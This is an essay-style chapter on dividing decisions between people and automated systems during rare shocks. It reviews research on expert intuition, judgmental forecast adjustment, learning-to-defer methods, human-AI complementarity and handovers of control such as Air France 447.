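Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of expert judgement. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or replaced it only if they foresaw a problem. They often made good decisions this way when they had no time to compare options.

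The two agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have been able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, using some cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

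Some rare shocks meet these conditions because they are rare only for the people they hit. A factory owner may see one serious fire in a lifetime, but the fire commander has seen many. Similarly, AI weather models could forecast Dubai's record rain because their data included comparable storms from other places.

The lockdowns of 2020 did not meet the conditions, since no supermarket manager had practised for one. Financial crises probably fall somewhere in between, because a central banker may live through only two or three, and it can take years to find out whether a rescue was wise. Even a well-practised profession can meet a case that its practice did not cover. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had been unexpectedly damaged.

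Experts may still notice that something is unusual before they know what to do about it. Some doctors, for instance, recognise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness. Experts can therefore give useful warnings, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether their next idea is right, because it depends more on how well the information fits together than on how good the information is.

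Feedback can also mislead people when their own actions cause the outcome they predicted. In the early 20th century, a physician felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches about who was about to develop typhoid. He was often right because he did not wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself. Similarly, a bank whose high interest rates push borrowers into default mistakes those defaults for evidence that it judged their risk correctly.

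Less predictable conditions do not necessarily give people an advantage over formulas. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas do clearly better than people when cues are weak, because formulas use the cues consistently. They also do well in very regular settings, where people's attention lapses. But a formula needs the right variables, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A shock can make both the formula and the person perform worse, and only measurement can show which is affected more.

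### How planners adjust forecasts

Companies commonly let planners adjust a computer's demand forecasts, so researchers can compare the original forecasts with the adjusted ones. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

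An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives more detail on the three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, and the retailer, which forecast weekly. The errors in the table are percentages of actual sales, averaged after excluding the most extreme 2 percent.

| Adjustment | Error before | Error after | Adjustments in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
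| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they got the direction right about as often as chance. The percentage error measure exaggerates the harm from upward adjustments, because a forecast can be far more than 100 percent too high but never more than 100 percent too low. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error from 20.2 to 17.6 percent. The typical increase improved the forecast, but some very large overshoots pushed up the average error.

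The manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 74 percent of their larger increases and 55 percent of their smaller ones, probably because planners make large changes when they have solid news, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when they are tinkering. In an earlier experiment that the study cites, people kept adjusting forecasts even though a screen showed that this was reducing accuracy and costing them money.

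Planners also erred when making large adjustments, because the more important a piece of news seemed, the more they tended to overestimate its effect. In a shock most adjustments are large, so planners will probably often get the direction right but overshoot, especially for products in demand. This extrapolates from records of ordinary events between 2003 and 2005. There is little evidence on how overrides of sales forecasts performed during the pandemic. The best comparison of people and models in that period comes from epidemiology.

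### Forecasting Covid-19 by hand

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked people to forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead, from October 2020 to March 2021. Participants saw past figures and set a range of likely values by hand. The researchers averaged these forecasts and compared them with a combination of other research teams' models, about five on average. They mainly used the weighted interval score, which works like an average error for forecasts that give a range, so lower is better.

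For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 11 percent lower than the combined models. A model that roughly continued the latest trend in infections scored 40 percent higher. For deaths, the crowd scored 26 percent higher than the combined models.

The difference between cases and deaths fits the broken-leg argument. Governments tightened restrictions that autumn. Cases then fell in Poland but levelled off and rose again in Germany, according to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. People could read about new restrictions before these affected the figures. Deaths follow cases after a delay, and a model can calculate that relation more consistently than a person. Bosse and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that avoiding large errors mattered a great deal to the overall score and that the crowd's scores varied less than the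 models'. Language models extended rapid growth too far in similar conditions.

The crowd was small, and its ranges were too narrow. Thirty-two people took part, typically about six for any one forecast, and most dropped out after their first submission. The only two who took part every week had helped write the study. The models also involved some human judgement, since research teams commonly adjust a model when its output looks implausible.

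A follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, found a smaller human advantage, if any. From May to August 2021, the crowd did about as well as a combination of European models on cases and deaths, though the result depended on details of the scoring. Some participants forecast only how many people each infected person would infect, and a program used this to calculate cases and deaths. This method worked about as well as direct forecasts for cases but worse for deaths.

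Familiarity with a disease may matter too. Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people beat computer models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was almost new to the Americas. One outbreak is weak evidence, but the result conflicts with the common view that people do better than models when an event is new. With flu, forecasters had many past seasons to learn from, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require.

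### Stock analysts against a machine

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built a program to predict share prices 12 months ahead. They trained it on company accounts and disclosures, industry data and economic indicators, but not on analysts' forecasts. They then compared its predictions with 948,054 price targets that 11,341 analysts had set for the same companies.

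*Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (Maryland Smith Research, 2024) reports that the machine beat the analysts in 54.5 percent of forecasts from 2001 to 2018, the figure in the version of the study published in 2024. The 2022 draft put it at 55.9 percent and attributed about 69 percent of the machine's lead to human biases that a statistical correction could remove. The same calculation with the published figures gives only about 22 percent, so the reason for the machine's lead is less certain than the lead itself.

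The analysts did better with companies that were small and rarely traded, drew their value from intangible assets such as research, faced fast-changing competition, or were at risk of financial distress. The machine did better when it had a great deal of public information to process. An analyst who knows a struggling company may have a good idea whether its lenders will give it more time, which its accounts do not show. Cao and colleagues also see the pattern as a sign that machines handle unfamiliar situations badly.

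That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data. Maryland Smith Research mentions the pandemic as an example of distress, but the sample ends in 2018. A company can also be in distress in a calm year, when analysts have seen many similar cases. Counting wins does not show how large each side's errors were.

Cao and colleagues also studied extreme errors, which they defined as those larger than 90 percent of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. In the published version, giving the analysts' forecasts to the machine as an extra input avoided about 90 percent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 percent of the machine's. The analysts' forecasts therefore contained information that the machine lacked. But a program did the combining, so the result does not show that analysts would make good use of a machine's advice.

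Newer models have probably reduced the analysts' advantage. A language model can read local news about a small company, and the best AI forecasting systems now match superforecasters on ordinary questions. People probably still have an advantage when the relevant information isn't written down, such as what a supplier said on the phone. They may also still be better at conditional questions, such as what would follow from a new policy.

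### Too little fear, then too much

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare events. Someone who works in a business for 20 years has an 82 percent chance of never seeing an event that happens, on average, once a century. In laboratory experiments published in 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned the odds of gambles by trying them out tended to give rare outcomes too little weight, while people who read a description of the odds tended to give them too much.

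After a disaster, people can become alarmed about a risk they used to neglect. In the United States, more households buy flood insurance after a flood, and the number then drifts back towards its old level, though the danger has usually changed little. A company that has just run out of masks may likewise stockpile them and neglect other threats.

People can also underreact to the latest event. In experiments published in 2011, Mirko Kremer, Brent Moritz and Enno Siemsen found that forecasters reacted too strongly to recent errors when demand was stable, and too weakly when it was changing fast. The planners in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* paid most attention to the latest movement in sales, and adjustments in the same direction as that movement tended to bring the greatest gains. A planner who has learned to ignore noise in quiet years may respond too slowly in the first weeks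 of a shock.

### Stress, agreement and noise

Stress can make people misread information that a machine has recorded correctly. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation suggested that stress and the crew's expectation of an attack had distorted how they read the data. The navy then began a research programme on decisions under stress.

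Groups can make such errors harder to correct. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. Kahneman and Klein describe organisations gradually silencing objections as they commit to a plan. They recommend a premortem, in which team members imagine that the plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down the reasons. People think of more objections when they treat the failure as certain. This is evidence that the method produces more criticism, but it does not show that the method improves decisions.

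Sales forecasts are also open to pressure. The companies in the study by Fildes and colleagues settled their forecasts in meetings that usually included marketing and sales staff. In an earlier study of a multinational company, 92 percent of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

People are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used each clinician's rules, including the bad ones, but applied them the same way every time.

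Averaging several people's judgements reduces this noise. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of *s* and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* judgements has an error variance of

*s*² · [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Suppose each judge's forecast error has a standard deviation of 60 packs. If six judges' errors are independent, the error of their average forecast has a standard deviation of about 24 packs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 46. In a shock, people follow the same news and talk to each other, so their errors are probably strongly correlated and averaging helps less. Averaging still requires little more than a few extra people's time, and it reduces errors that a manager forecasting alone would have no one to offset.

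### Planners choose what to override

Planners adjust a forecast when they think they know something relevant, so their success with the products whose forecasts they adjust is a poor guide to how they would do with the rest. A company that reads about the benefits of large adjustments and orders its planners to make more of them may gain less than it expects, because the extra adjustments would be based on less information.

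For products that planners did adjust, researchers can compare the computer's forecast with the planner's, but cutting a forecast can itself reduce sales. The company may produce less and sell out, and the low recorded sales then make the cut look right. This effect could explain part of the success of downward adjustments.

Decisions are harder to judge than forecasts. The online lenders that stopped lending in March 2020 were in effect overruling their models, but refused loans leave no repayment record, so it is hard to tell whether the lenders were right.

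Bosse and colleagues avoided much of the problem because their crowd predicted the same quantities as the models every week, although people could drop out at any time. Cao and colleagues paired each analyst's forecast with one from the machine, but analysts still choose which companies to follow.

The strongest study design randomly assigns the power to override. In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported such an experiment at a car parts retailer. Overrides by merchants lowered profits on average, but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. These products have a short sales history, so merchants are more likely to know something that the data do not show. The experiment took place in ordinary trading, where a new product is a much milder surprise than a lockdown.

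### Shocks that favour people

People have the best chance of improving on a model when they have private information about a shock or understand its cause, and have time to use what they know. A caterer who hears a lockdown announced is in this position, as is a company whose supplier privately warns that its factory will close next week. So is an experienced fire commander, who can recognise a danger in seconds.

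The flash crash of 2010, by contrast, was over before traders could use what they came to understand about it later that day. People also have little to add when a shock leaves the important relation intact, as Covid-19 did with the relation between cases and deaths. A completely new disease is hard for both people and models, because people may know nothing about its cause that isn't already in the model.

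Even in favourable cases, people tend to know the direction of a change better than its size. A lender that has marked its loans to airline staff can therefore prepare for several possible default rates, then use the first repayments to narrow the range. Marking groups of cases also saves time. In an afternoon, a supermarket planner can list the products that office closures will affect, which is far quicker than reviewing each order.

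## Models for dividing decisions between people and machines

A planner can correct orders in a lockdown only if the company has already decided which orders people may change and which the program sends automatically. Engineers have proposed rules for this since the 1950s. The older rules permanently assign each type of task to people or to machines. Newer rules assign each case separately, which suits shocks better in principle but requires knowing which cases the machine will get wrong.

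### Fixed divisions of work

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better. Machines were better at speed, force, repetition, calculation and doing many things at once. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from examples and using judgement. This division left people to handle events that nobody could plan for, and later versions of the list explicitly included low-probability events among the things people handled better.

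Parts of Fitts's list soon became outdated, since no controller remembers as much as a computer can store. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. He argued that once engineers can describe a person's task precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can build a machine to do it. People would then keep only the tasks that engineers had not yet been able to describe. Fitts's report also cautioned against assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down.

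In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model with ten levels of automation instead of a simple choice between person and machine. Six of those levels would look like this in a shop.

| Level | What the program does with an order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the manager does all the work |
| 4 | Suggests one quantity |
| 5 | Suggests a quantity and orders it if the manager approves |
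| 6 | Orders it unless the manager objects within a set time |
| 7 | Orders it and then informs the manager |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the manager |

The model also splits a decision into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and each stage can have its own level of automation. A shop could fully automate how it collects sales data and still let the manager choose the quantity.

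Levels 5 and 6 look similar on a normal day but differ greatly when a shock leaves the manager with too many orders to check. Unchecked orders stay unsent at level 5, so shelves may empty, but go out at level 6 even if they are absurd.

The scale allows for automation that adapts to the situation, but it has no rule for when to change level. A shop would still need one for moving from level 7 to level 4 when a lockdown begins. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the American military stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they focus attention on the machine rather than on how it works with people.

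### Four arrangements

Research on organisation design sorts divisions of labour between people and machines into four arrangements, based on whether the two do the same task or different tasks, and whether they work in sequence or in parallel. When they work in sequence, only the last output directly determines the result, whereas in parallel both outputs do.

| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
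| Different tasks | The program forecasts demand and the buyer decides the order | The program estimates demand, the buyer estimates what suppliers can deliver, and the shop orders the smaller amount |
| Same task | The program sets an order and the buyer reworks it | Both set an order separately and the shop takes the average |

Averaging a program's forecast with a buyer's helps when the two make different errors. If the program forecasts demand of 100 packs, the buyer forecasts 600, and actual demand is 400, the average of 350 is closer than either forecast. If both are too low, at 100 and 200, the average is worse than the buyer's forecast. Averaging also needs a human forecast for every order, so it suits a few large decisions.

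The arrangement also affects what people can learn. A buyer who sees only the orders a program flags does not find out how the others turned out. If the company reports only whether the final order was good, neither the buyer nor the people who maintain the program can tell which part to correct.

### When to pass on a case

Deferral is a division by case. The machine handles most cases and passes individual ones to a person. If L_M and L_P are the losses when the machine and the person decide, and c is the cost of referral, the machine should pass on case x when

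E[L_M | x] > E[L_P | x] + c.

In the earlier example, the machine loses 1 on a normal day and 50 on a shock day, while the person loses 2 and 30. After an alarm from the monitor described earlier, the chance of a shock is about 14 percent. The machine then expects to lose 7.8 and the person 5.9, so referral pays if it costs less than about 1.9. Without an alarm, the machine expects to lose 1.1 and the person 2.1, so the machine should keep the case. More generally, if p is the probability of a shock, referral pays when

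1 + 49p > 2 + 28p + c, or p > (1 + c)/21.

With free referral, this is the earlier threshold of 4.8 percent. If referral costs 1, the threshold rises to 9.5 percent.

The next table compares this policy with the alternatives, before the cost of referral.

| Who decides | Average daily loss | Average loss on the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Machine every day | 1.49 | 50 |
| Person every day | 2.28 | 30 |
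| Person after an alarm, machine otherwise | 1.38 | 34 |
| Person on shock days only (a perfect alarm) | 1.29 | 30 |

Even when most alarms are false, the person and machine together have a lower average loss than the better of the two alone, which is called complementarity. The average loss falls by only 7 percent, but the loss on the worst days falls by 32 percent. A shop that could go bankrupt after one bad week might therefore reasonably pay more than 1.9 for each referral.

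The machine should refer the cases where a person would improve most on its decision, which are not always the cases where it performs worst. Suppose the expected loss on one order is 10 if the machine decides and 9.5 if the person does, while on another order it is 4 with the machine and 1 with the person. If the person has time for only one, they should take the second, because that reduces the expected loss by 3 instead of 0.5. This choice matters most in a shock, when hundreds of alarms may arrive at once and each extra referral leaves the person less time for the others.

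### How a system learns to defer

In practice the machine has no table of losses and has to estimate them from records. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard method, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced in 2020. It needs past cases that include both the right answer and the answer a person gave. If all mistakes are equally bad and referring a case to a person adds no loss, the machine should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the most likely answer is.

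The system gives a score to each possible answer and one more to deferral, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For each training case, it tries to minimise

−log(share of the right answer) − 1[person was right] · log(share of deferral),

where 1[person was right] is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the share of the right answer, and the second raises the share of deferral whenever the person was right. For cases of a given kind, let q_k be the probability of answer k and a the person's chance of being right. The best shares are then q_k/(1 + a) for each answer and a/(1 + a) for deferral, so deferral has the largest share exactly when a is at least as large as every q_k.

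For example, suppose 70 percent of a certain kind of borrower repay, and a loan officer judges such borrowers correctly 80 percent of the time. The shares are 0.39 for "will repay", 0.17 for "will default" and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the system passes the application to the officer.

Because q and a are both estimated from past records, the deferral rule can fail for the same reason as the prediction it is supposed to guard against. In the earlier example of loan applications from airline staff, if past records showed that 95 percent of these applicants repaid and that loan officers judged them correctly 90 percent of the time, a system trained on those records would decide these applications itself rather than pass them to an officer. It would still do so in April 2020, when an officer who had read the news would know that these applicants had become less likely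 to repay.

The worked example avoids this problem only by assuming that the alarm's 80 percent detection rate is known. If a deferral rule has never been applied during a lockdown, its detection rate for lockdowns is unknown.

### Deferral when the inputs change

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two systems that had learned when to defer to a person with five that deferred whenever a measure of their own uncertainty passed a threshold. They tested the systems on 101,442 photographs of the inside of the eye, about 3 percent of which showed glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. A good system defers on the images it would get wrong, so its accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more.

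Even on ordinary images, the learned systems did this only up to a point. One got worse after deferring about 15 percent of images, and the other after about 40 percent. One had also learned a shortcut and mainly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise, this system's accuracy on the images it kept fell at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly.

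Several of the uncertainty measures performed better, and one called SWAG performed best. It trains a single network but keeps a range of plausible settings for it, and treats disagreement among the resulting predictions as uncertainty. But the uncertainty-based systems were generally overconfident, and a small change in the threshold could make some of them defer every case. None of the seven systems could acceptably classify photographs from a different camera, so testing their deferral on those photographs would have been meaningless.

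The study covered one disease and included no human decisions. Noise and blur also change how an image looks, which an uncertainty measure can detect. A threshold on uncertainty would not have helped with the worst of the 2020 sales-order tasks, where the models' confidence rose as they failed.

Rare cases can also go to the wrong expert. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that if one expert is best for most cases, a learned rule tends to send that expert nearly everything and overlook specialists who are seldom needed. For example, a rule that never consults a pandemic specialist could be right on 99 percent of days. Their method changes how training penalises errors. The usual remedy is to show the system more examples of rare cases, but they object that this makes the training data differ from the real distribution of cases. The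 method did better than an existing one at choosing among image classifiers and language models. The experts were all models, so the tests do not show how well the method would route cases to human specialists.

### Updating the rule as conditions change

A system can also keep revising its estimates while it runs. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that either uses its own forecast or consults another forecaster for a fee. Conditions are assumed to switch between several hidden regimes, such as calm and turbulent periods, and the system learns from past records how the forecasters' errors move together in each. When it consults one forecaster, it can therefore revise its estimates for the others.

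On one dataset, the system bought a forecast in every round when the fee was 0, in 60.6 percent of rounds at a fee of 0.8, and in none at a fee of 6.4. It had the lowest cost on all three datasets tested, although on this one most of the gain came from choosing the right forecaster rather than from deciding when to buy a forecast. The forecasters were again models. The system learns the characteristics of each regime from its archive and keeps them fixed in use, so it would have to treat a shock unlike any earlier period as one of the regimes it has already learned.

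People's accuracy also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their system tracks how often a person's recent answers were right and decides more cases itself when the person seems to be tiring.

In an image test with simulated people, whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored such changes. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave gains of 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could have been due to chance. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a similar result. Its simulated experts slowly exchanged fields of knowledge, and the share of cases sent to each expert changed with their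 skills.

These methods could help in the later weeks of a crisis, when staff are exhausted. However, Mou and colleagues assume that the task stays the same, and a shock changes it. Their system also gets information about a person only from the cases it refers to them, so if it stops referring cases to a tired planner, it cannot detect that the planner has recovered. They suggest occasionally referring a few extra cases to check.

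### How authority affects effort

The deferral rule treats the person's expected loss as fixed, but that loss depends partly on how hard the person works. In 2020 Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans analysed a manager who can give a decision either to an employee or to an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the manager wants, but the employee may discover something useful by investigating, and will investigate only if the result is likely to matter. When the employee's effort is valuable enough, the manager may do better by giving the employee authority, and even by investing less in making the AI reliable.

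An invented example shows why. Suppose a buyer can spend an hour phoning suppliers. The effort lowers her well-being by 1 unit, and acting on what she learns raises it by 2, through satisfaction or a bonus. If she decides every order, she makes the calls. If the program decides 60 percent of the time, her expected gain falls to 0.8 and she stops. Under the alarm policy above, she decides on fewer than 6 percent of days, so acting on the information would have to raise her well-being by more than 17 units to justify the calls.

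A company that improves its machine can therefore end up with a person who is less prepared for the rare cases where one is needed. It could pay the buyer to keep in touch with suppliers whether or not the program refers an order to her. The model contains no shocks, and the strength of the effect in real companies would have to be measured.

In 2025, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky proposed dividing decisions between people and AI based on how people are measured to respond to AI predictions, without a theory of why they respond that way. A designer shows people predictions at various levels of confidence and records how accurate their decisions are at each level. Suppose the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. When it is 95 percent sure, people who see its prediction are right 92 percent of the time, and when it is 60 percent sure, they are right 68 percent of the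 time. The designer should automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

Their own experiment, on checking factual claims online, supported this kind of division. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. Automating the cases where the AI was confident was valuable, but showing people its predictions on the rest added very little. The method allows for lost effort because the measured accuracy already includes its effect. But a company would normally take the measurements in quiet times, and in a shock the AI may be right only half the time when it is 95 percent sure.

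### Why people delegate badly

In the models described so far, the machine or its designer decides who handles a case, but in many workplaces a person decides when to rely on the machine. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared the two arrangements in experiments with 902 people. The task was to choose the right label for a photograph from ten options, and the AI was an image classifier that performed at least as well as people.

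When the AI passed images to people, the two together did better than the AI alone, even when the people were not very good at the task. When people decided which images to pass to the AI, the combination did no better than the AI alone. People who were then taught a sensible rule, to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain, followed it diligently but improved only slightly.

People delegated poorly because they misjudged which images they could label correctly, not because they distrusted the machine. They kept some images they got wrong and gave the machine some they would have got right. Fügener and colleagues use the term "metaknowledge" for the skill these people lacked, which is judging one's own ability accurately.

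Metaknowledge, or knowing which cases one is likely to get wrong, can matter more than skill. Suppose a person would get 70 of 100 images right, a machine is right on 80 percent of any set, and the person delegates 30 images to it. If she delegates exactly the 30 she would get wrong, the pair gets 70 + 24 = 94 right. If she picks the 30 at random, the pair gets 49 + 24 = 73 right, fewer than the 80 the machine would get alone.

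Experience may not solve the problem. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved metaknowledge, and other research in which experts had less of it than novices. A manager who decides to overrule the program in a crisis is making the same kind of judgement, with less practice than most people have at recognising animals. The machine's advantage in delegating is no more reliable in a shock, because it depends on the machine's confidence still being informative.

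### What combinations achieved in experiments

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2024. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) reports the main figures in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

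| Experiments | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The standard is strict. Combinations of people and AI usually did better than people alone, so a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge could still gain from adding AI. Combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than on decisions.

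The last two rows matter most for shocks. Judging by the figures, combining the person and the machine could help if a shock makes the person better than the machine. But the experiments compared tasks on which people were better with tasks on which AI was better. They did not test what happens when people have grown used to a superior machine and it suddenly gets worse, as happens in a shock.

Results with newer models are not much more encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from over 420 people and from GPT-5-mini to questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The model alone was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer from several people was right 49.9 percent of the time. Choosing between the two based on how confident each was raised accuracy to only 69.3 percent.

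The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9 percent of the questions. Perfect routing could therefore have reached about 78 percent. Confidence-based routing achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, mainly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues then gave people help on the questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not clearly improve on questions the model got wrong. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with reading long texts but not with detecting deception. Stronger models may leave people fewer errors to correct.

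### When it is safe to use a machine's advice

Theory helps explain why gains are hard to get. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. Unless such a rule in effect always follows the same party, in some situations it is less accurate than the least accurate party. Knowing each party's overall accuracy is not enough either, according to earlier research described in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026).

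The theorem does not rule out combinations that use additional knowledge. One party can safely be responsible for catching only the other's obvious errors, as when somebody knows that the professor has broken his leg. High confidence is not enough, since a confident person can still be wrong.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can benefit from an AI forecast without knowing how good it is, which is the usual position at the start of a shock. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person is willing to assume, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. Let v be the share of the variance in the person's own forecasts that is noise. In their basic model, the person can give the AI some weight with a guaranteed gain only if

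γ < δ · v.

If δ is 0.5 and 40 percent of the variance is noise, γ has to be below 0.2. For a better forecaster with 10 percent noise, γ has to be below 0.05. If the forecaster's and the AI's errors tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and the condition holds easily. When they read the same news and make the same mistakes, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, and a good forecaster may do best to ignore it.

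Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench questions, the correlation between their errors was 0.96, and a cautious combination did no better than the human forecasts after a statistical correction. Some of that correlation is unavoidable. If a person and a model both give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, even if 30 percent was a good estimate. On predictions of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3 percent.

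Asking the model to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the social science experiments. On the experiments, the error of the combined forecasts then fell by about 6 percent, although the model's own forecasts became less accurate. A company choosing a model to advise its planners might therefore prefer one whose mistakes differ from theirs over one that scores slightly higher alone.

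### The shortage of tests with rare shocks

Hardly any of this evidence comes from rare, damaging events. The photographs, test questions and survey experiments involved fairly ordinary cases, in which all errors were roughly equally serious. The studies of changing conditions used noisy images, gradual drift or models in place of people. The meta-analysis reports results by type of task and by the relative skill of people and machines, but not by how rare the events were.

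Such experiments are difficult to run. If 1 in 100 tasks is a shock and each participant does 200 tasks, a participant meets two shocks on average, and 13 percent meet none. Making shocks more common would give more data but change people's behaviour. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. So a trial with frequent shocks would probably overestimate how well people catch them in a real job.

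Average accuracy, the usual measure, would also miss much of the benefit. In the worked example, deferral reduces the loss on the worst days from 50 to 34, but it reduces the average loss only from 1.49 to 1.38, a difference that a small experiment could easily fail to detect. Researchers could measure the effect on the worst days by giving more participants a single shock each, at an unpredictable point in a long run of ordinary cases, and reporting the shock cases separately.

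## Handing control to people in the middle of a shock

A deferral rule passes a single loan or order to a person, who can usually take some time over it. In a handover, a person takes control from a machine while events are under way, as when an autopilot switches off in a storm. Handovers often fail in a shock, even though *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks them as the least demanding of three kinds of human oversight, below catching a machine's errors and achieving complementarity.

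### What a handover requires

A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, and have the time, skill and authority to act. If each of these five conditions is met 90 percent of the time when the earlier ones are met, the handover works only 59 percent of the time.

People cannot notice every problem, so they often rely on the machine to alert them when it needs help, which it may not do if it has misinterpreted the situation. The robotaxi company Waymo took its cars off American freeways in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an opinion piece by a transport campaigner (Hatlestad, 2026). Presumably the cars did not recognise the closures.

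People who take control in a shock may notice the problem without understanding it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots noticed the disconnection at once but apparently never understood that the aircraft had stalled, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had also never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

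The time people need also varies widely. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had enough time to check the report, and a trading halt is meant to give people such time.

People may also lack the authority to take control. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote assistants advise a car but do not drive it. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises the possibility that a car could reject everything an assistant suggests. A car that accepts all advice is also dangerous, because the advice may be unsafe. Senator Markey's office reports that seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal accident investigation casts doubt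 on this.

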